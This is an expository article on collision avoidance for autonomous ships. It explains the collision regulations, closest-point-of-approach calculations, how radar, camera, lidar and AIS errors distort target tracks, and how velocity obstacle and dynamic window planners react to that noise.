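# Collision avoidance for autonomous ships under sensor noise

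## Autonomous ships, the collision rules and reactive avoidance

An autonomous ship can perform some or all of its functions without human control. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), which also covers vessels that still carry a crew. A computer can take over collision avoidance, which involves detecting other vessels, estimating where they are going, deciding whether any will come too close, and changing course or speed in time. It does this among crewed ships and under the same traffic rules, the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). "Own ship" usually means the ship making the decision, and a "target ship" is another vessel it may have to avoid.

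### Autonomous navigation in service

Some large ships, including four in Japan, already navigate autonomously on commercial routes under human supervision. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances the programme behind the Japanese ships, reports that both the classification society ClassNK and the transport ministry have certified their navigation systems. The ships range from a 65-metre container ship to the 174-metre cargo ship Hokuren Maru No. 2, whose route to Hokkaido runs through heavy fishing traffic and thick fog. All four operate at "Level 4", a label borrowed from cars. The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) defines it as navigation without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The label describes what the system can do, so a Level 4 ship may still have crew on the bridge.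 According to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*, experienced crew stay aboard the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto and can override the system, and two centres on shore support the four ships.

Norway is in a similar position. The electric cargo ship Marit can cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, but in mid-2026 it was awaiting final approval and still carried two people who could take control, according to the research institute SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*. One engineer ashore oversees three Norwegian ships that sail without a chief engineer aboard. The next goal is to move the navigator ashore.

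Elsewhere the software mostly assists a human bridge team, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The Korean firm Avikus supplies such a system as standard equipment on new HD Hyundai ships. Avikus and three partners are also studying an unmanned bridge for a very large ore carrier, but the bridge would be empty only in defined low-risk conditions such as open ocean, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, calls the crewless ocean-going cargo ship a longer-term challenge, both technically and under the IMO's new and still voluntary code. Small uncrewed craft already survey seabeds and inspect pipelines commercially.

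### From the sensor to the rudder

An autonomous ship goes through several steps between first detecting another vessel and turning to avoid it. Waltz and Okhrin (2022), in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, group these steps into navigation, guidance and control.

An autonomous ship's navigation system estimates the ship's position and motion from satellite positioning and inertial sensors, and its surroundings from radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). The situational awareness system detects vessels in this data and links successive detections of the same vessel into a track, a running estimate of its position, course and speed. Many vessels also broadcast their position, course and speed by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles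 using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) recommends that an autonomous ship use AIS without depending on it. Many small craft carry no transponder, and those that do can transmit wrong data.

Guidance uses the tracks to assess the risk of collision and produces a path, or a new course and speed. Control converts the commanded course into a rudder angle and the commanded speed into engine power. The ship then moves, and the next measurement comes from a new position. An error early in this chain affects the later steps, because even a good controller executes a mistaken course command as precisely as a correct one.

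The last link is also the slowest. The standard equation of motion for a ship, which Larsen and colleagues use in their simulations, is

M·dν/dt + C(ν)·ν + D(ν)·ν = τ.

Here ν contains the forward speed, the sideways speed and the rate of turn. M is the ship's inertia, including that of the water the hull sets in motion. C accounts for describing the motion in a frame that turns with the ship, D is the damping by the water, and τ contains the forces and turning moment from the propeller and rudder. The control system can change only τ. The larger M is, the longer a given τ takes to produce any speed or rate of turn. The ship also has to rotate before its track bends.

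Larger ships respond to the rudder much more slowly. For ships of the same shape at the same speed, the rudder's turning moment grows with the cube of the length, while the inertia that resists turning grows with the fifth power, so doubling the length cuts the initial turning acceleration to about a quarter. Rule 6 of the COLREGs therefore includes stopping distance and turning ability among the factors to consider when choosing a safe speed.

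The vessels in this research differ greatly in size, which matters when interpreting the results. Waltz and Okhrin simulate a 320-metre tanker, while Larsen and colleagues simulate a 1:70 scale model of a supply ship. The sea trials in *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues, 2019) used an 8.45-metre boat capable of 18 m/s, which can recover from a late decision that a tanker could not.

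### Reactive and deliberative avoidance

Reactive collision avoidance chooses a manoeuvre from current or very recent sensor information, over a short horizon and with little planning. Deliberative avoidance uses more information and plans further ahead. Larsen and colleagues give the standard description of deliberative systems as "sense-plan-act" and reactive ones as "sense-act".

The velocity obstacle method is a typical reactive algorithm. For each target, it computes the set of own-ship velocities that would end in a collision if the target kept going in a straight line, then picks a velocity outside all of those sets. The calculation takes little computing time, so the ship can repeat it often and respond quickly when a target turns without warning or the sensors detect a small boat late. However, the method plans only a short time ahead, and the best manoeuvre for the next minute may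 lead own ship into a gap between a second vessel and a shoal, where no good manoeuvre remains. Deliberative methods such as A*, which searches a network of possible positions for the best route, can avoid such traps but need more computation.

Eriksen and colleagues consider the old border between the two somewhat artificial, since few algorithms now use only the current sensor reading. They prefer to speak of short-term and long-term avoidance, and they combine both in three layers above the ship's speed and course controllers:

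- The top layer plans a nominal path from start to destination. It covers long distances and may ignore moving vessels altogether.
- The middle layer follows that path while avoiding all obstacles over a long horizon. The COLREGs belong naturally here, because working out who must give way can take some reasoning.
- The bottom layer handles what the middle one misses: sudden manoeuvres and late detections. It needs the most detailed model of own ship, since a manoeuvre that the hull cannot perform is useless at short range. It also serves as a backup if the middle layer fails to find a path in time.

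Reactive avoidance is the bottom layer, so it handles the hardest cases, with the least time and often the shortest tracks to work from. It cannot leave the traffic rules entirely to the layer above, because people on the other ship still have to understand a last-minute manoeuvre. Eriksen and colleagues therefore build parts of the COLREGs into their short-term algorithm too.

### The rules that algorithms encode

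The COLREGs set out how mariners should judge an encounter and what each vessel should do, but they contain few numbers. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* reproduces them alongside the American inland variants.

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times, by sight and hearing and by "all available means" that suit the conditions. Under Rule 7, a ship must use all available means to determine whether a risk of collision exists, and must treat the risk as real if in doubt. If the ship has working radar, proper use includes long-range scanning and systematic plotting of detected objects. The rule forbids assumptions based on "scanty information, especially scanty radar information". A single radar return, or a track only a few sweeps old, is a natural example. Under the same rule, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing of an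 approaching vessel does not appreciably change, and may exist even when the bearing does change, particularly near a very large vessel or at close range.

Under Rule 8, a manoeuvre to avoid collision should be positive, made in ample time, and large enough to be readily apparent to another vessel watching by eye or radar. The ship should avoid a succession of small alterations, because the other vessel may not notice them or may misread them. A turn therefore also serves as a signal, and Larsen and colleagues point out that the sharp manoeuvre this calls for is often not the most energy-efficient one. Rule 8 also requires the ship to check the effect of its action until the other vessel is finally past and clear.

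Rules 13 to 15 sort encounters between power-driven vessels into three kinds. (Rule 13 applies to sailing vessels as well.)

| Rule | Situation | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13, overtaking | One vessel comes up on another from more than 22.5° behind the other's beam, the line straight out from its side | The overtaking vessel keeps clear until it is finally past |
| 14, head-on | The two meet on reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses | Both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side |
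| 15, crossing | The courses cross, and the case is neither of the above | The vessel with the other on its own starboard side gives way, and avoids crossing ahead if circumstances allow |

Under Rule 13, a ship in doubt about whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and Rule 14 sets the same requirement for head-on meetings. Rule 15 has no such requirement. An algorithm needs a number for "nearly reciprocal" courses, and Eriksen and colleagues note that developers often use a margin of 6° either way.

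Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action to keep well clear. Rule 17 requires the other vessel, the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed at first, so that the give-way vessel can predict its motion. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre once the give-way vessel is evidently failing to act, and must do so once the two are so close that the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. If the stand-on vessel manoeuvres before it must in a crossing, it should not, circumstances permitting, turn to port for a vessel on its own port side. A program that implements these rules needs a way to judge from the other ship's track whether that ship is responding, and a criterion for when to stop waiting and manoeuvre.

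Because the collision rules lack numbers, researchers have been selective about which ones they encode. Larsen and colleagues found Rules 6 and 8 particularly hard to quantify and concentrated on Rules 14 to 16. Eriksen and colleagues complain that papers often use "COLREGs-compliant" for algorithms that follow only some of the rules, and they call their own algorithm "COLREGs-aware" instead. Their caution seems right, since "compliant" means little until the reader knows which rules were encoded and with what thresholds. Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels in sight of one another, and a different rule applies in fog.

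### Time and distance at the closest point of approach

Most avoidance systems reduce an encounter to two numbers. Let p be the target's position relative to own ship, and v its velocity relative to own ship. If both vessels hold course and speed, their separation after time t is |p + v·t|. The square of that distance is smallest where its derivative, 2v·(p + v·t), equals zero. Solving for t gives the time to the closest point of approach, and putting that time back gives the distance there:

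TCPA = −p·v/|v|²

DCPA = |p + v·TCPA|

A negative TCPA means the vessels have already passed their closest point. If v is zero, the separation never changes and TCPA is undefined. A simple alarm goes off when TCPA is positive and both DCPA and TCPA are below their thresholds, which the COLREGs do not specify.

Suppose own ship heads north at 8 m/s. A target 2,000 m east and 2,000 m north of it heads west at 7 m/s, and every measurement is exact. With east as the first coordinate, p = (2,000, 2,000) m and v = (−7, −8) m/s. Then p·v = −30,000 and |v|² = 113, so TCPA is about 265 s. At that moment the target is about 142 m east and 124 m south of own ship, so DCPA is about 188 m and the target passes astern.

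The bearing test also indicates a risk of collision here, because the target starts at a bearing of 45° and its bearing changes by only about 1° in the first minute. The target is on own ship's starboard side, so own ship must give way under Rule 15. If own ship held its course, it would cross the target's bow, which it should avoid under the same rule.

Ships can collide even when the DCPA is 188 m, because DCPA measures the distance between two points and ships have length. If both vessels were 320 m long, with the points amidships, the target's bow would hit own ship's starboard side after about 263 s. Many systems therefore surround each ship with a safety domain, a zone that other vessels should stay out of.

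Suppose, for simplicity, that own ship can turn 30° to starboard instantaneously. If it turns immediately, it passes behind the target with a DCPA of about 626 m. Turning after two minutes reduces the DCPA to about 262 m. Turning after three minutes reduces it to about 79 m, which is worse than not turning, and turning at around 206 s would put the two points on a collision course. A real ship also takes time to turn. If that lag is equivalent to a one-minute delay, a helm order given at two minutes has the effect of an instantaneous turn at three.

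## How radar, cameras and lidar misreport other vessels

The DCPA of 188 m in the crossing example came from exact positions, courses and speeds. A real ship has to estimate all of these, and DCPA reacts strongly to errors in the target's course. Suppose own ship gets everything right except that course, which is really due west, or 270°:

| Estimated course of the target | Estimated DCPA | Apparent passage |
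|---|---|---|
| 260° | 404 m | Astern of own ship |
| 268° | 231 m | Astern |
| 270° (true) | 188 m | Astern |
| 272° | 146 m | Astern |
| 280° | 23 m | Ahead of own ship |

An error of 2° changes the predicted passing distance by about 43 m, much less than the length of a large ship. An error of 10° in one direction makes a close pass look like a wide one. In the other direction, it makes the target appear to cross just ahead when it will pass astern, so own ship may choose a manoeuvre for the wrong situation.

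Radar and AIS can misreport a ship's course by more than 10°. In *NavEYE*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) recorded radar, AIS and camera data on a voyage through the channels off Zhoushan in China, and placed a GPS logger on a 62-metre roll-on/roll-off ship to check the data. On average, the radar's course for that ship was off by 11.6° and the AIS course by 15.2°. These figures come from only one ship, but the team picked it for its fixed route and regular behaviour, so it was probably one of the easier ships to track.

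### Kinds of error

The situational awareness system works out a target's course from a series of radar or lidar positions, because neither sensor measures course directly. This calculation can go wrong in several ways.

| Error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings scatter around the true value | The radar position of a steady ship jumps about from scan to scan |
| Bias | All readings are off in the same direction | An antenna 1° out of alignment shifts every bearing by 1° |
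| False detection | The system detects a vessel where there is none | A wave returns a strong echo |
| Missed detection | A vessel within range produces no detection | A wooden boat returns too weak an echo |
| Dropout | Data about a target stop for a while | The target enters a sector that the ship's own mast blocks |
| Delay | The reading was right, but for an earlier moment | An AIS position is 10 seconds old |
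| Wrong association | The system attaches a detection to the wrong target | Two ships pass close together and their tracks swap |

Simulations commonly model only the first row, with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) error:

measured distance = true distance + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²)

The error ε is Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance σ², and is usually independent from one measurement to the next. If σ is 10 m, about 68% of readings fall within 10 m of the true distance and about 95% within 20 m. Lee, Theotokatos and Boulougouris (2024), in *Robust Decision-Making for the Reactive Collision Avoidance of Autonomous Ships*, add this error to a simulated lidar. They use a Gaussian because noise has many causes, and it is hard to know them all in advance.

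The model describes scatter reasonably well but leaves out the errors in the other six rows. Its mean of zero excludes bias. Under the model, every reading comes from a real object, arrives on time and carries the right label, and no object in range goes unmeasured. If σ is a single constant, the spread of the errors is also the same at every distance and in all weather.

Averaging reduces noise but not bias. The mean of 25 independent readings with σ = 10 m has a standard deviation of 2 m, but a bias of 10 m is still 10 m after any number of readings. Good performance with a large σ also doesn't show that a system can handle a boat its sensors miss.

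### The sensors compared

The resolutions in the next table come mainly from *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, a review by Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) of sensing in fog, rain and darkness. The radar and lidar ranges come from Lee and colleagues. Resolution is the smallest separation at which two objects still appear as two, which is related to accuracy but not the same.

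| Sensor | Typical range | Update | Resolution or accuracy | What degrades it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-band radar | Up to about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | Every 2–3 s | 1–15 m in distance, 0.5–1° in bearing | Sea clutter, rain, snow |
| S-band radar | As above | As above | 10–30 m, 1–2.3° | Sea clutter, and rain to a lesser degree |
| Visible camera | As far as visibility allows | Many images a second | Fine in bearing, poor in distance | Fog, rain, darkness, glare, spray |
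| Thermal camera | Medium | Many images a second | Typically 640 × 512 pixels | Heavy rain, hot backgrounds |
| Lidar | A few hundred metres, rarely some kilometres | Around 10 times a second | About 2 cm, 0.01–0.05° | Fog, rain, snow, reflections from water |
| AIS | Tens of kilometres | Every 2–10 s from large ships under way, often 30 s from small craft | About 10 m | Silent or false transmitters, radio interference |

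### Radar

A marine radar sends out microwave pulses from a rotating antenna. The delay of the echo gives the distance, and the direction of the antenna gives the bearing. The International Maritime Organization's *Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, which covers ships' radars from July 2008, allows a distance error of 30 m or 1% of the selected range scale, whichever is greater, and a bearing error of 1°.

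Because the bearing error is an angle, its effect grows with distance. A one-degree error shifts a vessel's apparent position sideways by 49 m at the starting distance of the crossing example (2,828 m) and by 194 m at six nautical miles. The standard also allows a radar to merge two objects at the same distance if they are less than 2.5° apart, which is about 123 m at the example's starting distance. A tug and a barge close beside it may then appear as a single echo.

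The radar positions off Zhoushan had a root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, of 215 m. Liu, Liang and colleagues model the variance of the radar error as a constant plus a term that grows with the square of the distance, so a single σ would be too large for nearby targets and too small for distant ones.

Waves and rain also return echoes, known as clutter. Clutter produces false detections and can hide a real target whose echo is no stronger. Raising the detection threshold removes clutter but also removes small boats. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) lists wooden boats and floating debris among the objects radar may miss.

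Ships carry two kinds of radar partly for this reason. X-band, with a wavelength of about 3 cm, separates targets better, while S-band, at about 10 cm, works better in rain and clutter. Liu, Song and colleagues say that X-band radar will fail in poor visibility, which seems too strong, at least for fog. Their own comparison lists rain and snow as problems for X-band but not fog, and *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* (Benham and Mangelson, 2026) describes marine radar as highly resilient to both fog and heavy spray.

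Rain degrades sensor performance, but good numbers are scarce. For clear conditions, the International Maritime Organization specifies minimum ranges at which a target must show up in at least 8 of 10 scans, with a false alarm probability of 1 in 10,000. For rain of 4 and 16 mm an hour and for rougher seas, it only requires the manual to state how much performance drops. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) simulated rain of 50 and 100 mm an hour and found significantly greater uncertainty in target position and velocity. Waves also rose with the rain in those simulations, so the result does not separate the two effects.

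Radar also has blind spots in any weather. It has a dead zone close to the antenna, and masts and superstructure block some directions. On the Norwegian uncrewed boat that Larsen and Mathiassen (2026) used in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, the radar covered distances from 50 to 1,612 m and had a 65° blind sector astern, where an overtaking vessel could approach.

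### Visible and thermal cameras

A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly. The one off Zhoushan was 12.5 m above the water and had 1,920 pixels across a field of view of about 63°, so one pixel near the centre of the image covers about 0.035°, or less than 2 m sideways at 2.8 km. Distance has to be estimated from how far below the horizon the target's waterline appears, and at 2.8 km a one-pixel error shifts that estimate by nearly 400 m. An uncorrected pitch of 0.1° causes an error of about three pixels. A camera is therefore useful for checking whether a bearing stays constant and for identifying the type of vessel, but calculating TCPA requires a distance from another source. Two cameras side by side can measure distance by comparing their images, though Lee and colleagues rate this as less accurate than radar or lidar.

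Fog reduces contrast in a predictable way. Liu, Song and colleagues give the standard model for the brightness of a pixel:

g = f·t + A·(1 − t)

Here f is the brightness in clear air, A is the light scattered by the fog, and t is the fraction of the ship's light that reaches the camera. t falls exponentially with distance, so a more distant ship fades into the colour of the fog. If visibility is defined as the distance at which t drops to 2%, t is about 14% at half that distance.

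Feng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions*, measured how haze affects ship detection. They rendered the same ship scenes in simulated haze at eleven levels of visibility and ran a detector trained on real maritime images. They scored it with mAP50, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by its box and the true box is at least half of their combined area.

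| Visibility | mAP50, hazy images | mAP50 after the best of six dehazing methods |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 m | 0.695 | 0.733 |
| 1,000 m | 0.466 | 0.622 |
| 800 m | 0.424 | 0.588 |
| 500 m | 0.156 | 0.451 |
| 300 m | 0.078 | 0.314 |

The detector's score falls most steeply as visibility drops from 800 to 500 m. At 800 m, the best dehazing method raised the score to that of untreated images at about 2,000 m. At 300 m, the best result was less than half the clear-weather score, and one of the six methods gave no improvement. Three other detectors showed similar trends. The haze was simulated, so the shape of the decline is probably more reliable than the exact values.

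Detectors can also fail in good weather if they were trained on unsuitable images. In the Zhoushan images, one general-purpose detector's score on the same measure rose from 58% to 91% after Liu, Liang and colleagues retrained it on ships.

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so they work in the dark. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (2026) included a detection contest on thermal images because ordinary cameras perform poorly at night and in low visibility. But with the same lens, a thermal image 640 pixels wide would have pixels three times as coarse as those of the Zhoushan camera, and thermal images show little texture to help recognise a vessel.

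### Lidar

Lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses, and its narrow beams make it the most precise of these sensors at short range. The maximum ranges that manufacturers achieve are a poor guide to how far away it can reliably detect a boat. In the Norwegian trials, lidar detected vessels reliably only up to 50 m and intermittently up to 80 m. In the crossing example, the two ships close at 10.6 m/s, so detection at 50 m gives less than five seconds of warning. That may be enough for a small ferry near a quay, but it is far too little for a large ship at sea.

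In the simulations of *MMUSV-Sim* (2026), most lidar methods did best on vessels 10 to 30 m long and worst on those of 100 m or more. Lidar beams may hit only part of a long hull, which leaves its centre and full length uncertain. If the lidar measures only the nearest 60 m of a 200-metre ship and the software takes that part for the whole, the estimated centre is 70 m from the true one. This bias persists as long as the view stays the same.

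Fog is worse for lidar than for a camera at the same distance, because the laser light has to cross the fog twice. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated road-driving dataset, uses the standard formula:

received power ∝ emitted power · exp(−2αR)

Here R is the distance and α measures how strongly the fog absorbs and scatters light. *FogDrive* defines visibility as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%. A lidar echo from that distance retains 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of its clear-air strength. In the worst sea fog, the loss can exceed 450 decibels per kilometre, according to *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025). At that rate, the fog weakens a pulse about 30,000 times on the 100 m round trip to a boat 50 m away.

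The droplets also scatter some light straight back. When this light is stronger than the echo from the target, the simulated lidar in *FogDrive* records a point in the fog instead of the target. The same fog therefore causes both a missed detection and a false one, and the measured distance is always too short. Gaussian noise with mean 0 cannot reproduce this bias, however large its σ. Raindrops can also appear as obstacles.

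### AIS

AIS receives data that the target transmits, whereas the other sensors measure the target directly. Weather hardly affects AIS, and it can identify a ship that a headland hides from radar. But besides the missing transponders and wrong data already mentioned, a crew can switch AIS off. *Comparative Analysis of the Usefulness of AIS* (Wawruch, 2020) cites IMO guidance that officers should not rely on AIS alone.

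Delay also causes position errors, because a boat moving at 7 m/s covers 70 m in 10 seconds and 210 m in 30. Satellite positioning is accurate to about 10 m, but the AIS positions off Zhoushan had a root-mean-square error of 87 m. Old messages may explain much of the difference, although Liu, Liang and colleagues do not break the error down by cause.

A Gaussian is a more reasonable model for the radar course errors in that trial than for the AIS course errors. For Gaussian noise with mean 0, the root-mean-square error is about 1.25 times the average absolute error. The ratio was 1.24 for radar (14.4° against 11.6°) and 2.2 for AIS (34.1° against 15.2°), which points to occasional very large AIS errors among many small ones. Some of the large errors may come from subtracting courses without allowing for the jump from 359° to 0° at north.

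### From detections to a track

Meyers, McCord and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel*, tested a tracker, the software that builds tracks, on the Charles River in Boston. Their small uncrewed boat had a radar that completed a scan every 2.5 seconds. For each target they run a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements. It repeats three steps:

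1. **Predict.** The track holds the target's position p and velocity v, with an estimate of how uncertain they are. The filter assumes constant velocity, so the predicted position after Δt seconds is p + v·Δt. It also increases the uncertainty, since the target may have turned or changed speed.
2. **Associate.** The predicted uncertainty defines an ellipse, the gate, around the predicted position. Only detections inside the gate can belong to the track. If several tracks and detections compete, the software picks the combination with the highest total likelihood. On the river it also rejected any match more than 25 m away, the distance a boat would cover between scans at 10 m/s.
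3. **Update.** The filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the new detection. For one coordinate, the new estimate is prediction + K·(measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R). P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement. If they are equal, K is ½. If the measurement has nine times the variance, K is only 0.1. The same comparison corrects the velocity.

If a target produces no detection, the tracker can only predict its position. On the Charles this typically happened when a boat came so close to the bank that its echo merged with the land, and the software kept such targets for two scans. Trackers often ignore all detections on charted land, which can also leave vessels near the shore undetected. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) found that a more precise map of the shore allowed earlier detection of vessels leaving a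 dock.

All this smoothing is needed because velocity is much harder to estimate than position. Suppose each radar position has a random error of σ = 25 m, about half a degree at the distance in the crossing example. A velocity calculated from two positions 2.5 seconds apart then has a standard deviation of 25·√2/2.5, or about 14 m/s, which is twice the target's speed and supports Rule 7's warning about scanty radar information. Fitting a straight line through a full minute of scans reduces the standard deviation to about 0.28 m/s.

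However, that line also averages in old data. If the target suddenly turns, the one-minute fit reflects only about a sixth of the change in velocity after 15 seconds, and about half after 30 seconds. At the example's closing speed, the ships come about 320 m closer in 30 seconds. A Kalman filter weights old data differently, but the same compromise applies. If it allows for stronger manoeuvres, it responds sooner to a turn but lets more noise into the estimated course. The International Maritime Organization asks for both effective smoothing and the earliest possible detection of manoeuvres, without saying how to balance them.

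Its accuracy limits, which Wawruch reproduces, are surprisingly wide. They apply with 95% probability to ships capable of up to 30 knots, when neither vessel is manoeuvring:

| Time of steady tracking | Relative course | True course | DCPA | TCPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11° | No limit | 1.0 nautical mile (1,852 m) | No limit |
| 3 minutes | 3° | 5° | 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) | 0.5 minutes |

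After three minutes, a radar could show the crossing example's DCPA of 188 m as zero or as 700 m and still meet the standard. Wawruch adds that the certification tests check these limits with simulated targets free of noise and clutter. Type approval therefore does not guarantee that a radar is accurate enough for an autonomous ship that needs to distinguish a DCPA of 100 m from one of 200 m.

Wrong associations are most common in crowded water. Liu, Liang and colleagues tested how often software matched AIS messages to the right radar targets. When it compared positions alone, 70% of its matches were correct in open water and 51% in ports and anchorages. Adding speed and course raised these figures to 83% and 81%. The remaining errors are serious because a wrong match can give one ship the course of another, and averaging over a few more scans will not necessarily correct the error.

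### What fusion gains and when it fails

Sensor fusion combines measurements of the same target. The simplest method gives more weight to sensors whose measurements scatter less. If errors are independent and unbiased, the best weight for AIS is σ_r²/(σ_a² + σ_r²), where σ_a and σ_r are the standard deviations of AIS and radar. With 10 m for AIS and 30 m for radar, AIS gets 90% of the weight, and the combined standard deviation is 9.5 m, hardly better than the 10 m of AIS alone. The larger benefit is that each sensor can provide information another lacks. Radar supplies the distance that a camera lacks, the camera helps identify the source of an echo, and radar can detect boats without AIS.

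Averaging position data from different sensors requires the right weights. Off Zhoushan, an average with fixed weights had a position error of 100 m, compared with 87 m for AIS alone. Weights that accounted for radar error increasing with distance reduced the error to 70 m. Using distance as well as bearing also helps match ships in a camera image to the right tracks. In a narrow channel, bearing alone matched only 13% of the ships correctly, compared with 75% for bearing and distance together.

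Larsen and Mathiassen show that fusing lidar with radar can badly weaken the track of a distant boat. Their lidar scanned 10 times a second and their radar 0.8 times, so about 12 lidar scans arrived between two radar scans. The tracker assumed that every sensor had a 40% chance of detecting any target, wherever it was. A boat 500 m away was well beyond the lidar's range, but each empty lidar scan still counted as evidence that the boat was gone. Each one multiplied the weight of the boat's track by 0.6, leaving 0.2% of the weight after 12 scans.

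This combination of radar and lidar scored 42.0 out of 100 for tracking, while radar alone scored 74.3. The combined score rose to 80.1 when the tracker used a detection probability that depended on each sensor's range and blind sectors, and to 81.4 when it also used a better model of clutter. The test covered only two sequences, but any tracker that treats a vessel beyond a sensor's range as absent will lose targets in this way.

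Sensor dropouts also need careful handling. When Liu, Liang and colleagues simulated a loss of AIS and switched straight to radar, the target's estimated position jumped by 210 m. Blending the old track into the new data over a few seconds cut the jump to 23 m. A second viewpoint can help detect vessels that are hidden or far away. In *MMUSV-Sim*, pooling lidar data from several craft raised the detection score from about 51 to 80 at 150 to 200 m, but by less than 5 points within 50 m.

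Weather limits sensor fusion because it can degrade several sensors at once. Fog affects both visible cameras and lidar, which need light to pass through the droplets, so a ship with only those two has little redundancy. Radar and AIS should still work. Heavy rain is a harder case because it degrades visible and thermal cameras, lidar and X-band radar together. Multiplying each sensor's probability of missing a vessel would then make the system look safer than it is, so risk analysts treat such weather as a common cause of failure.

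The hardest target to detect is probably a small wooden or plastic boat without AIS in heavy rain and a rough sea. Its radar echo is weak and surrounded by clutter, camera images lose contrast, and lidar may pick it up only in the last seconds. S-band radar is least affected by the rain, but its coarser resolution makes it less suitable than X-band for finding small boats.

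## How planning algorithms respond to noisy target estimates

A planning algorithm recalculates own ship's course and speed from the latest tracks every few seconds, so a track error can result in the wrong manoeuvre. Because the error changes from scan to scan, the manoeuvre can also change each time, whereas Rule 8 calls for a few large alterations that other ships can recognise.

### Velocity obstacles

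The velocity obstacle method needs the target's estimated position and velocity, and a distance R that the two vessels should keep between their centres. It treats own ship as a point and the target as a circle of radius R. The two tangents from own ship to that circle form a cone with half-angle

θ = arcsin(R/d),

where d is the distance to the target. If own ship's velocity relative to the target points into the cone, and neither vessel changes course or speed, they will come within R of each other. Adding the target's velocity to every point of the cone gives the velocity obstacle itself. Of the velocities outside it, the method often picks the one closest to the velocity own ship would otherwise choose.

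A velocity obstacle planner applies the same test as an alarm on DCPA and TCPA. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach Metrics* (Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues, 2026) proves that for vessels more than R apart, a velocity lies in the velocity obstacle exactly when TCPA is positive and DCPA is at most R. Any error that distorts DCPA therefore distorts the set of permitted velocities.

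With R set at 300 m, the half-angle in the crossing example is about 6.1°. The next table shows how far own ship would have to turn at a constant 8 m/s to leave the velocity obstacle.

| Estimated course of the target | Estimated DCPA | Smallest turn | Smallest turn to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260° | 404 m | None | None |
| 270° (true) | 188 m | 4° to port | 18° |
| 280° | 23 m | 10° to starboard | 10° |

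Even with exact data, the smallest turn, 4° to port, is a poor choice because another ship would hardly notice it and it takes own ship across the target's bow. Course errors of 10°, which are typical of radar data off Zhoushan, change the result to no turn or a starboard turn. Allowing only starboard turns keeps the direction consistent, but the size of the turn still varies from 0° to 18°.

Underestimating the target's speed by 1 m/s makes the distance at closest point of approach (DCPA) appear to be 400 m, while overestimating it by 1 m/s makes the DCPA appear to be zero. A bearing error of 1° rotates the collision cone by 1° and changes the DCPA by about 49 m.

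The smallest velocity change that leaves the cone is also fragile because it lies on the cone's edge, where about half of all small errors put the true velocity inside. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) tested this method on simulated drones with Gaussian errors in position and velocity. It prevented fewer conflicts than a method that pushes the aircraft apart along the line between them at their closest point. The gap was widest at low relative speed, where the same velocity error changes the direction of relative motion more. A sideways error of 1 m/s turns a relative velocity of 10.6 m/s by about 5°, but turns a relative velocity of 3 m/s by about 18°. At sea, the obvious example of low relative speed is one ship slowly overtaking another.

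### The dynamic window

The dynamic window algorithm starts from own ship's current speed and rate of turn and works out which combinations of the two the engine and rudder can reach in the next moments. These combinations form the window. The algorithm predicts own ship's path for each one, rejects paths that hit a target, and scores the rest on clearance and progress towards the desired course. It then sends the best combination to the controllers. Because the window contains only reachable values, the algorithm never commands a turn that the hull cannot make.

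An error in a target's estimated course or speed shifts its predicted path, which changes the calculated clearance for every candidate maneuver. If a port turn and a starboard turn have similar scores, a small error determines which one the planner chooses, and the planner may switch to the other after the next scan.

Schuster, Blaich and Reuter, in *Collision Avoidance for Vessels using a Low-Cost Radar Sensor*, describe a German project that tried to allow for imprecise radar by building a model of the sensor's accuracy into the planner. Later, in May 2017, researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) tested a radar tracker with the dynamic window algorithm on the Telemetron, the 8.45-metre boat mentioned earlier, in the Trondheimsfjord. They knew that the tracker's course estimates were too rough, so they added a least-squares step to smooth them before the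 planner used them. *Radar-based Maritime Collision Avoidance using Dynamic Window* (Eriksen, Wilthil and colleagues, 2018) describes this step.

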